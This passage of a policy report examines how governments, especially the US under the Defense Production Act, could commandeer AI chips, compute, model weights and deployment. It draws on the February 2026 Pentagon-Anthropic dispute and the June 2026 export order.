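# State powers to commandeer computing power, AI models and AI deployment in emergencies

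## What does it mean for a state to commandeer part of the AI stack?

In February 2026, the US defense secretary threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its AI model Claude to the military without the company's own restrictions, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. The department has since withdrawn the order, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

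Governments have long commandeered ships, factories and railways in wartime, taking private property or the work of private companies for official use. Many of the laws that allow this are older than the AI industry. An AI service is also awkward to commandeer, because it depends on several assets that different companies own, often in different countries. It is unclear whether these laws let a state control whichever part of AI matters most or only halt activity, and the answer may vary by country and asset.

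### The four layers

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines the AI stack as the hardware and software components that make up a complete AI system. Dividing the stack into four layers is enough for thinking about state control.

The AI stack starts with chips, the specialized processors, also called accelerators, that do the arithmetic for training and running models. Data centres house them by the thousand and supply electricity, cooling and network connections. Chips in a working data centre provide what the industry calls compute. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with the files and enough compute can run the model. Deployment means making the model available to users, usually over the internet from the servers of the developer or a cloud company.

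The layers vary considerably in how many companies and countries hold them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared them using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's share of a market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins logic and memory into an AI chip, so that step scores 8,100 (0.9² × 10,000). Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Cloud computing scores only 1,410, although three companies hold 63 percent of the market.

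For models, Akimitsu's figure is lower still, near 1,150. It is a rough proxy, because it comes from usage on one platform that routes requests to many developers' models. When models are grouped by the developers' home country instead of by company, the figure is about 5,539 (provisional, for part of 2026), because nearly all of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The country figure is more relevant to state power, since two governments can have legal authority over almost all the companies in a competitive market.

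Electricity does not fit the index because what is scarce is grid connections, and these take years to get. A new US power plant typically waits about five years for permission to join the grid. A government can quickly order a data centre to serve different customers, but it cannot commandeer a substation that has not been built.

A state that controls one layer of the AI stack does not automatically control the others. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that weak control at one layer limits control at every layer above it. For example, a ministry that holds a copy of a model's weights but rents its servers from a foreign cloud company can lose the service if that company cuts it off. Strong control of a lower layer does not give a state control of the layers above it, either. Taiwan hosts about 92 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication, according to Akimitsu's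 figures, but this does not give its government a copy of any American model or a say over chips already in a data centre in Virginia. A government that seized that data centre would have the machines, but might be unable to open encrypted files stored on them.

### Chokepoints

A chokepoint is a layer or a supplier that others depend on and cannot quickly replace. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) gave the idea its current form in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new participant gains most by joining where the others already are. Companies build the hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over a hub can then cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect").

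To control a hub on its territory, a state needs domestic institutions that can order the hub's operator to act. Those institutions may let it collect information through the hub but not exclude other states. Farrell and Newman compared two cases. In financial messaging, the system banks use to tell each other about transfers, the United States and its allies could do both. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but in 2019 it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's exclusion.

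Akimitsu adds an economic reason why chokepoints work mainly by denying supply. A small percentage rise in an input's price raises the product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If an input makes up 1 percent of the cost of a chip, even doubling its price adds only about 1 percent to the chip's cost. But if the input is unavailable, the chip cannot be made at any price. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is a negligible part of their cost, and China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned their sale to the United States in 2024. Farrell and Newman argue in *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, that the United States had such weapons largely to itself for two decades, but other powers now have chokepoints of their own.

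Market share is an imperfect guide to where chokepoints lie. A buyer with a year's stock has a year to look for another supplier, and a customer may still depend on one supplier in a market that has many. In February 2026, for example, many capable models were for sale, but Claude was the only one running on the US military's classified systems. Axios reported that officials would need a replacement ready before they could cut ties.

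### Six forms of control

The table lists forms of state control from lightest to heaviest, ranked by how much a company legally gives up.

| Form of control | What the government does | What the company keeps | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Requires records, reports or test results | Its property, customers and plans | Secrecy towards the government |
| Jump the queue | Places an order that the company must fill ahead of others | Its property and payment for the order | The choice of whom to serve first |
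| Direct production | Decides what the company makes, or who gets it | Ownership and daily management | The choice of product or customer |
| Forbid | Bans an activity or requires a licence for it | Its property, staff and other business | Income and customers from that activity |
| Take possession | Occupies or runs the asset, normally for compensation | Legal title and a claim to payment | Use of the asset while the state holds it |
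| Own | Acquires the company or its assets | Whatever price the state pays | Control and future profits |

American law has examples of most of these. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) surveys the statutes that could apply to advanced AI. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) covers several rows of the table. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to make developers report how they trained and secured their largest models and how those models performed in safety tests. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used it to have orders for masks and ventilators filled first. The act also provides for allocating materials, services and facilities, which comes close to directing production, but Bullock and colleagues note that no administration has used that authority since the Cold War.

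Export rules are the main way to forbid. The Commerce Department can send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the June order as one of these letters. The closest power to taking possession in the survey is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets a president seize or shut down electronic devices, which might include servers, in a national emergency. In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues thought its use unlikely and also expected little aggressive use of the DPA, partly because recent administrations had been cautious. The February 2026 threat suggests that past caution is a poor basis for prediction.

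The table lists the forms in a legal order, which may not match how much harm they do. A company may survive a three-week occupation of one of its buildings but be ruined by a ban on its main product. The forms also overlap. A government that can refuse a licence can also grant one with conditions, and a company with no other way to resume serving its customers may agree to changes that no law could have ordered directly.

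### Power to stop and power to use

The six forms involve two kinds of legal authority. A power to stop lets a government forbid or suspend an activity, such as access to a model, while a power to use lets it make an asset or a company work for the government's purposes.

Suppose a government wants to cut off public access to a model that a company serves from one data centre. An official sends the company a letter, an engineer there changes the access settings or shuts down the servers, and the official can check the result by trying to log in. The government needs only the company's compliance, which the threat of penalties will usually secure. It doesn't need a copy of the weights, any chips, or staff who understand how the model works.

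To run the model for itself, the government needs the weights, any keys that unlock them, and enough suitable chips in a building with power and cooling. It also needs the software that divides the model among those chips and handles users' requests and, for as long as the service runs, people who know that software. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) counts deployment and updating among the continuing costs of AI and points out that the chips lose value quickly as better ones replace them. Safeguards need upkeep too. Anthropic kept customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days so that it could find and shut down jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions. A government that took the weights would have to do such work itself or run the model without it.

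An easier option is to leave the company in place and order it to serve the state, because the weights, chips and staff are already together. But the government then depends on people who may not want to do the work, who can resign, and whose effort is hard for an outsider to judge. Checking that a service is off is much easier than checking whether engineers under compulsion have adapted a model as well as they could have.

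The power to stop is still limited. It works best where one operator controls users' access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies on their own machines, and the state has no single operator to order. Bullock and colleagues explain that US export rules generally do not cover published software. Models with published weights are widely used. In July 2026, Chinese ones alone accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on the routing platform that Akimitsu used. How quickly a stop takes effect also depends on the layer. An order against deployment can take effect the same day, whereas a ban on selling new chips leaves the old ones running and takes years to have an impact.

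### How an emergency power works

Emergency powers temporarily give a government more legal authority than it normally has. A law granting them has to specify what event triggers them, who may declare that the event has happened, what the declaration allows the government to do, and how the powers end. The event may be a war, an epidemic, a shortage or something as vague as a threat to security. In many countries the constitution itself grants the powers and lets the head of state suspend some rights.

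In the United States, emergency powers come mainly from Congress. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025), an essay by Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, sharply criticizes President Trump's use of these powers. Goitein writes that the president has broad discretion to declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and that a declaration makes available powers in 137 provisions across federal law. The Brennan Center counts 13 more that are available only when Congress declares the emergency.

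A declaration gives the government only the powers in those provisions. When President Biden tried to cancel student debt with an emergency power, the Supreme Court held that the provision allowed only smaller changes to repayment terms. Some powers also have additional conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA, lets a president block transactions and freeze assets in response to a foreign threat. On Goitein's reading, it sets a much higher bar for seizing property, which the government may do only when the country is in armed hostilities or has come under foreign attack, and only if the property belongs to a foreign enemy.

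Ending an emergency can be harder than starting one. Some powers lapse automatically. The president's control of the Washington police, for example, ends after 30 days unless Congress extends it. Other powers last until the president or Congress ends them. When Congress tried to end the emergency that Trump had declared in 2019 to pay for a border wall, he used his veto. Majorities of 248 to 181 in the House and 53 to 36 in the Senate fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

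Many of the strongest tools need no declared emergency. The Brennan Center points out that some statutes grant powers for particular crises without using the word "emergency". Export licensing is a standing system, and the official who runs it told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that the June letter to Anthropic had not required a review by other agencies, S&P Global (2026) reported. The DPA's powers depend on "national defense", a term Congress has widened to cover natural hazards and terrorist attacks as well as military supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*. Officials use the act's priority powers both in and outside emergencies, hundreds of thousands of times a year by the count in the Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Overview and Application of the Defense Production Act*.

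## What can the US Defense Production Act make a chip, cloud or AI company do?

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War so that the president could direct industry towards military needs. The original law had seven parts, called titles. In 1953 Congress let four expire, including one with a power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Titles I, III and VII remain. Title I lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before others. Title III lets the president offer companies money to expand production, and Title VII contains other powers, such as collecting information from industry.

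Only Title I can make an unwilling company supply something. Its main provision, 50 U.S.C. 4511(a), lets the president require a company to perform one contract before its others, require it to accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Agencies routinely use the power to reorder contracts in defense procurement, including for software and IT services. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes compelled contracts and allocation as largely untested.

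### How a rated order works

An agency can place a rated order, which the company must accept and fill before its ordinary business. Commerce Department rules set out the procedure, starting with the *Authority* section (15 C.F.R. 700.10). Presidents have divided the powers in Title I of the Act among six agencies. Commerce is responsible for industrial resources, which would include chips and servers, and the Energy Department for all forms of energy. The government might therefore need both departments to act if it wanted the machines in a data centre and more electricity to run them. Commerce's rules also exclude some communications services, and a cloud company might argue that part of its business is exempt.

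Commerce lets other agencies, such as the Defense Department, rate orders for approved programmes, including defence aircraft and military electronics. A company that receives a rated order must use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill the order. In the regulation's example, a manufacturer with a rated order for a navigation system must pass the rating on to its semiconductor supplier. An order for military servers could reach a chip designer in this way without any official contacting the designer. But Bullock and colleagues describe Title I as applying to US companies, so the rating probably loses its legal force when it reaches TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

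A rated order is either DO or DX. DO orders take preference over unrated orders, and DX orders take preference over DO and unrated orders. Commerce can also issue a directive that takes preference over all of these. A valid rated order must include its rating, an authorized signature, a statement that the company must follow the rules, and a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count). An agency that already has an ordinary contract with a cloud company can add a rating to it, and the company must give the order preference from the day it receives the change.

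The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Orders for emergency preparedness can shorten the deadline to six hours if a disaster has already happened, or 12 hours if one is imminent.

Normally the company has to accept a rated order. It can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders, or impose different terms. If it can't deliver by the requested date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet. It can delay the order because of earlier orders with an equal or higher rating, but not because of prior commitments to ordinary customers.

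A company may refuse a rated order if:

- the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment;
- the company doesn't supply the item or perform the service;
- the company makes the item only for its own use and hasn't sold any in the past two years;
- the buyer is a private company that makes the item itself; or
- filling the order would violate another Commerce order under the Act.

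All of these grounds apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so they are useful against a procurement officer who asks for too much but much less useful against an administration determined to get its way. The grounds about regular terms and products the company does not supply were central to the legal debate over the February threat against Anthropic.

Wilfully breaking the rules is a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies*, in the version that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, but the threat of prison might deter its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that disobeyed it would face the court's own penalties as well. Section 707 of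 the Act protects companies against damages for acts that result from following an order, so a customer whose work was delayed would have trouble suing.

### What an order for 100 megawatts would take

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts (MW). Suppose the Defense Department placed a DO order for 100 MW of its capacity for six months. This is hypothetical, although Bullock and colleagues mention proposals to use Title I for priority access to cloud computing in a crisis. The order would take 100/946, or about 10.6 percent, of the data centre. (A real order would probably specify a number of processors, because megawatts measure electricity and not computing.)

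Who would lose out depends on how the data centre is being used. Suppose, for illustration, that the operator rents 300 MW to outside customers and uses the remaining 646 MW for its own models. If 100 MW is idle, nobody is displaced, because the company only has to reschedule work when it can't otherwise meet the delivery date. If the data centre is full, the company must delay unrated work, but the rules don't specify whose. Taking all 100 MW from the outside customers would cut their capacity by a third, while taking it from the company's own work would cut that by about 15 percent. A customer with an earlier DO order would keep its place, but could lose it to a DX order.

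An operator that has never rented out any capacity, however, could refuse the order on the ground that it provides computing only for its own use. An operator that had rented out some capacity in the past two years would have to accept rated orders up to the quantity it had sold or the same share of its production, whichever was greater. The government can therefore compel cloud companies, which sell computing to many customers, more easily than an AI developer that uses its data centre only for its own work. Commerce could still override its own default rule and direct such a developer to accept the order.

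The other 846 MW would be unaffected. The operator would still own the building and the machines, run them with its own staff, and receive payment. The order would not transfer any model weights. The government also couldn't use it to conscript engineers, because ratings do not extend to employment contracts. The government would get working compute, but it would need to supply its own model or separately arrange to use someone else's.

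Rated orders have different effects at other layers of the AI stack. A chip company might have to divert finished processors that were about to ship to a cloud company, since the rules cover finished goods as well as those still in production. Priority does not increase the number of chips a factory can make this year. The rules also forbid buyers from using ratings to get more than they need or to get it earlier than they need it, which should limit stockpiling. Using ratings for factory expansion or production equipment requires specific authorization. For a company that sells access to a model, Rozenshtein explains that priority would give the government the same product as everyone else, only sooner. That is valuable when servers are overloaded, but at other times it adds little to what the government could get by opening an account.

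### Compelled contracts and allocation

The statute gives the government separate powers to put its orders first and to make companies accept them, though Commerce's rules combine the two. The first power changes the sequence of work that a company has already agreed to do, whereas the second makes the company take on work it would have turned down, perhaps because it doesn't want the military as a customer. Being made to accept an order is a fairly mild compulsion if the company already sells the product on standard terms. Lawyers disagree about how far this power extends to products that a company has never sold.

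Allocation lets the government decide how to divide up a resource, which goes beyond any single contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* describes three kinds of order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. Commerce could, for example, tell each large cloud company to hold back 5 percent of its AI processors. An allotment caps how much of a resource can go to a particular use, and could limit the compute available for training commercial models. A directive requires a company to do something or not to do it. Commerce could use one to move a data centre from training a chatbot to modelling an epidemic, or to stop a company from using its facilities for a particular purpose.

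The government could therefore use these orders to block work as well as to demand it. Bullock and colleagues describe how it might try to build a partial licensing system for AI out of Title I. It could allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its conditions, or order developers that didn't meet them to put other work ahead of training potentially dangerous models. They think this would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before it.

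The regulations let Commerce use allocation only if rated orders can't meet defence needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the normal economy. Commerce must first write a plan that names the resource, the suppliers, the duration and the likely effect on civilian markets. Before it can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the commerce secretary must find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and the president must approve the finding. Commerce must also spread allocation orders fairly among suppliers, without making anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. That last requirement fits a general chip shortage much better than an attempt to single out one AI company.

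The government has little experience of using the Act's broadly worded allocation power. It rationed aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers during the Korean War. Rozenshtein reports that James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the government has barely used allocation since.

Accounts conflict on whether the government used its allocation power during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bullock and colleagues write that the Biden administration never invoked it. Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes FEMA allocating scarce supplies. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as allocation, since Rozenshtein discusses it together with compelled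 contracts. Even if all these actions count, they involved medical goods in a pandemic and so provide little evidence about whether a court would let the government ration computing.

### Paying for production under Title III

Under Title III, the government can offer companies loans, loan guarantees and subsidies, buy their products, or commit to buying products they haven't made yet. Companies can decline these offers, so Title III is a poor tool for controlling an unwilling AI developer. It is better suited to building new capacity, which rated orders can't do.

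The Act's clearest use for AI hardware came in March 2023, when President Biden authorized Title III spending on printed circuit boards and advanced packaging for semiconductor chips, according to Bullock and colleagues. TSMC dominates advanced packaging, so this was an attempt to reduce reliance on a foreign supplier by paying for a domestic alternative. The authorization did not guarantee that any factory would be built. Title III money can generally go only to businesses in the United States and Canada, and in some circumstances to those in Australia and the United Kingdom.

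The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion from a single pandemic relief law. The Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. The main items the Service lists are critical chemicals ($6.8 billion), strategic materials ($6.4 billion) and missiles and munitions ($5.6 billion). Some of those materials may end up in chips, but the request is mostly for weapons and what goes into them.

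Before the government buys or subsidizes a product under section 303, the president must determine that the product is essential to national defense. Spending more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall normally requires an act of Congress, but the president can waive that requirement in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortage. Presidents have used the waiver fairly regularly, including in a series of energy determinations Trump made in April 2026. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) summarizes a determination that waives the usual requirements to support petroleum production, refining and logistics. Grabow argues in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties now use the Act to subsidize favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national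 defense.

The government can also use funding to influence companies. Bullock and colleagues suggest that it could attach conditions to Title III contracts, such as requirements that help it track AI hardware. In July 2025 the rare-earth mining company MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, and the company's filings cite section 303 as the legal basis. The Act doesn't explicitly mention buying shares, and some members of Congress have asked for more information about the government's authority to do so.

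### Information and voluntary agreements under Title VII

Before placing a rated order for compute, a government needs to know who has the right machines. Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Commerce Department has mainly used it for occasional surveys of defence-related industries. Its last survey of the American AI sector was in 1994, according to Bullock and colleagues.

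President Biden imposed a more ambitious reporting duty on AI developers in 2023 through Executive Order 14110. Companies had to report details of training, security and safety tests, as well as who owned and possessed the model weights. The duty applied even to companies that only intended to develop a powerful general-purpose model. The Commerce Department said it had begun requiring reports by late January 2024. Bullock and colleagues found no published details or proposed rules as of their July 2024 survey, so outsiders had little idea of what companies were sending.

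Critics argued that the DPA is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues thought these arguments were legally weak, but acknowledged that it was unusual to use section 705 so aggressively in peacetime and to require reports indefinitely instead of surveying an industry once. President Trump later rescinded the order, but section 705 did not change. A future administration could therefore bring back a similar duty without a new law, as long as the section is in force. The order only required companies to report and did not give the government a copy of the weights or the right to run the models.

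Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements with each other, with presidential approval, to help provide for national defense. Antitrust law forbids many agreements that limit competition, but section 708 gives companies a defense in court for actions that carry out an approved agreement. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards, or even agree to pause or limit the growth of their training runs. Because these agreements are voluntary, a company that didn't want to limit its training could decline to join.

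The administration used section 708 in June 2026, but for munitions. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the president found, in a memo, that fragile supply chains and production bottlenecks might impair the country's ability to expand its supply of missiles, munitions and other equipment. He authorized the defense secretary to arrange voluntary agreements. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said he wanted companies from across the defense industry to discuss supply problems together. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* likewise describes an effort by the munitions industry to collaborate in ways that might otherwise seem anti-competitive. Both reports concern defense supply chains generally, and neither describes a plan for AI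 companies to coordinate how they train or release models.

Two sections of Title VII also let the government recruit people who agree to serve. Under section 703, agencies can hire experts outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. Section 710 allows the government to train a reserve of executives who would take government jobs in a defence emergency, though Bullock and colleagues found that no units of this reserve were active in 2024.

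### Is the Act still in force?

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and it has done so at least 53 times since 1950. Recent renewals have been short. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, for the first time since 1990–91. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026. According to a February 2026 update of that report, the annual defence bill extended it again to September 30.

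The Defense Production Act's current extension comes from H.R. 6500, an African trade bill that the Senate turned into a temporary government funding law. Section 2004 moves the Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*. The Act therefore stayed in force through October, although the Congressional Research Service's August report gives the older expiry date.

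Congress might have to attach another renewal to a larger bill, as it did with the last three. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass full-year funding, another temporary extension or a mix of both. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that Congress still had to agree on a funding plan in December, and that disputes over the Iran war and military spending were also putting the annual defence bill at risk.

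Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders* explains that existing rated contracts continue during a lapse, but agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones. The law firm thinks agencies can arguably still place new rated orders under certain contracts that they had already rated. A cloud company with such a contract might have to keep giving the government priority, while a competitor without one would not have to accept new rated orders until Congress acted. The Act's sections on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies that comply have no expiry date, so they would remain in force.

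A longer-term bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the Act until September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill as of August. The bill would let the president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would also cap government shareholdings acquired under the Act at just below 15 percent of a company and raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information from $10,000 to $100,000. The emergency requirement might give AI companies little protection, because presidents have broad discretion to declare a national emergency.

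## Can the US government force a company to hand over or retrain a model?

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, came closest to testing this in February 2026, in its dispute with Anthropic. The military had used Claude since 2024 and, from March 2025, had access to Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers. That autumn the two sides began negotiating over a new military AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them, but would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Both sides accepted this history in a later lawsuit, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

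The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement, AP reported. So the dispute was largely about who would set the limits. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that his other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described the DPA threat as a threat to use the software even if the company didn't agree.

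Amodei refused on February 26. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that AI could assemble scattered records, many of which the government can already buy without a warrant, into a full picture of anyone's life. He considered current models too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but did not reject such weapons in principle. He also called Hegseth's threats contradictory, because one labelled Anthropic a security risk and the other labelled Claude essential to national security. The two threats can be partly reconciled, since a department may badly want a product and still distrust the company that controls it. But the court later cited the DPA threat as evidence that officials did not fear sabotage by Anthropic.

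The DPA threat faded within days. On Thursday a Pentagon spokesman repeated the deadline but threatened only the supply chain designation and an end to the partnership, which AP read as a retreat from the DPA. On Friday President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat. Trump did warn of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out, but he cited no law in his post that would compel it to help.

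So no court has ruled on what the government could have made Anthropic do under the DPA. The answer would depend on whether the government demanded the same model without the contractual limits, a model retrained to remove its safeguards, or a copy of the weights.

### The same model without contractual limits

In Rozenshtein's view, this was the demand most likely at issue in February, and it needed almost no engineering because Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in its usage policy. The company could not enforce them technically, see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. Officials were technically able to ignore the limits on the version they had, but the companies that hosted Claude for the military had also agreed to the policy, and Anthropic could have declined to supply the next model. A DPA order would have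 given the government a legal claim to use Claude on its own terms.

Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether Claude without the limits is an existing product on new terms or a new product. The government would argue that it is an existing product because the weights and capabilities are identical. It could add that Anthropic already sold Claude under different policies to different customers. The military's policy allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work that the commercial policy did not, which suggests that the limits are terms of sale and not part of the product. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) criticizes the Pentagon but takes seriously a further argument, based on democratic accountability: Congress, the courts and the chain of command normally decide what the military may do, and a supplier's contract is an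 odd place to add further prohibitions.

Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service. The military's policy had always prohibited the two disputed uses, and Anthropic could say that it didn't offer Claude to anyone without those limits. If so, the government was asking for something the company didn't supply, which is one of the default grounds for refusing a rated order. Anthropic could also argue that the government wouldn't accept its regular terms, which is another of those grounds. The government might reply that terms negotiated with one customer are not "regularly established", and the Commerce Department can override both grounds.

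If the priority power fails, the government can turn to its allocation power. The Act lets the president allocate a company's services "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defense requires, and the priority power has no equivalent wording. On the government's reading, the president could allocate Claude's services to the military on the condition that Anthropic's two prohibitions do not apply, without having to show that these were the company's usual terms.

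A company could object that allocation means sharing out something scarce, so the conditions govern who gets the resource and for what purpose, and do not let the president rewrite the seller's contract. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors would also have made it harder to argue that national defense depended on this one, although Claude was then the only such model on the military's classified systems. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the Act had never been used to dictate a company's terms of service.

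Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock's view that neither side's case is "a slam dunk", but thinks the broad allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right for this demand, because the company would not have to build anything. A court could still rule for Anthropic by relying on the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when the executive finds vast powers in ambiguous laws.

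### A retrained model

Anthropic builds some of Claude's safeguards into the model by training it to follow certain values and decline certain requests, so deleting a contract clause doesn't remove them. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. A government that wanted a model to stop refusing might have to order new training. According to the undisputed evidence in the lawsuit, Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it.

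That makes retraining look much more like a new product. Whether the DPA can compel a company to make one is an old question. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) traces it to the statute's wording. The president may require that "performance under contracts or orders" take priority, and "under" suggests a contract that already exists. But the same sentence lets him require "acceptance" of such contracts, which suggests that he can impose new ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security appear to take the broad view, including for products that a company does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it wanted this result.

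The pandemic did not settle the matter. General Motors and Ford do not normally make ventilators, so they worked with companies that do, and Baker says such questions were resolved case by case.

The text of the Act supports compelled retraining more than the new-product label suggests. The Act lets the president impose a contract on anyone he finds "capable" of performing it, whether or not they have done such work before. The right to refuse unfamiliar work comes from Commerce's regulations rather than the Act. Rozenshtein adds that the Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item, and officials could describe retraining Claude that way. They could also point out that Anthropic already does this kind of work, since Amodei's statement said the company was the first to provide custom models to national security customers.

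Lee and colleagues argue that removing a model's trained safeguards produces a fundamentally different system whose behaviour in high-stakes settings is unpredictable. They may overstate the difference, since by their own account Anthropic had tuned Claude Gov for national security work with fewer restrictions than the civilian version. But tuning a model so that it stops refusing to analyse foreign intelligence is different from making it reliable enough to choose targets. If Amodei was right that the technology could not yet choose targets safely, an order could remove the refusals without making the model reliable enough to do so.

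The Act protects companies from liability for following its orders, but Baker thinks this protection does not cover tort claims, which are lawsuits by people who have been injured. A company forced to build a model it considered unsafe might face such claims if the model failed. Baker says liability is also unresolved when the government asks for a product that a company doesn't ordinarily make or that relies on new technology. Compelled retraining could fit both descriptions.

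### The Apple precedent

The closest precedent for compelled retraining is the government's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to exercise their existing powers. In the best-known case, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a phone used by one of the San Bernardino shooters. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system that disabled the phone's protections against password guessing. The company fought the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on it.

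In a separate drug case in Brooklyn, a magistrate judge refused the government's request, concluding that it was asking for "authority that Congress chose not to confer" (quoted in Rozenshtein). The judge objected to the order's legal basis even though the work was comparatively easy, since the phone was an older one that Apple could already get into without writing a new operating system.

The DPA would give the government a stronger basis than the All Writs Act, which fills gaps in court procedure and contains no general power to make companies produce things. In the DPA, Congress expressly authorized the president to require companies to accept and perform contracts. Under a DPA order, a buyer also pays the company, and companies already know the rules. The Brooklyn judge's main objection would therefore be much weaker.

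Still, the Apple cases suggest how a court might react to a demand that a company build something at odds with its product. Retraining is also a vaguer task than unlocking a phone. The FBI could have judged Apple's software by whether it unlocked the phone. The military tests Claude with prompts that imitate real tasks, which can catch poor performance but may miss half-hearted retraining.

### Is training a form of speech?

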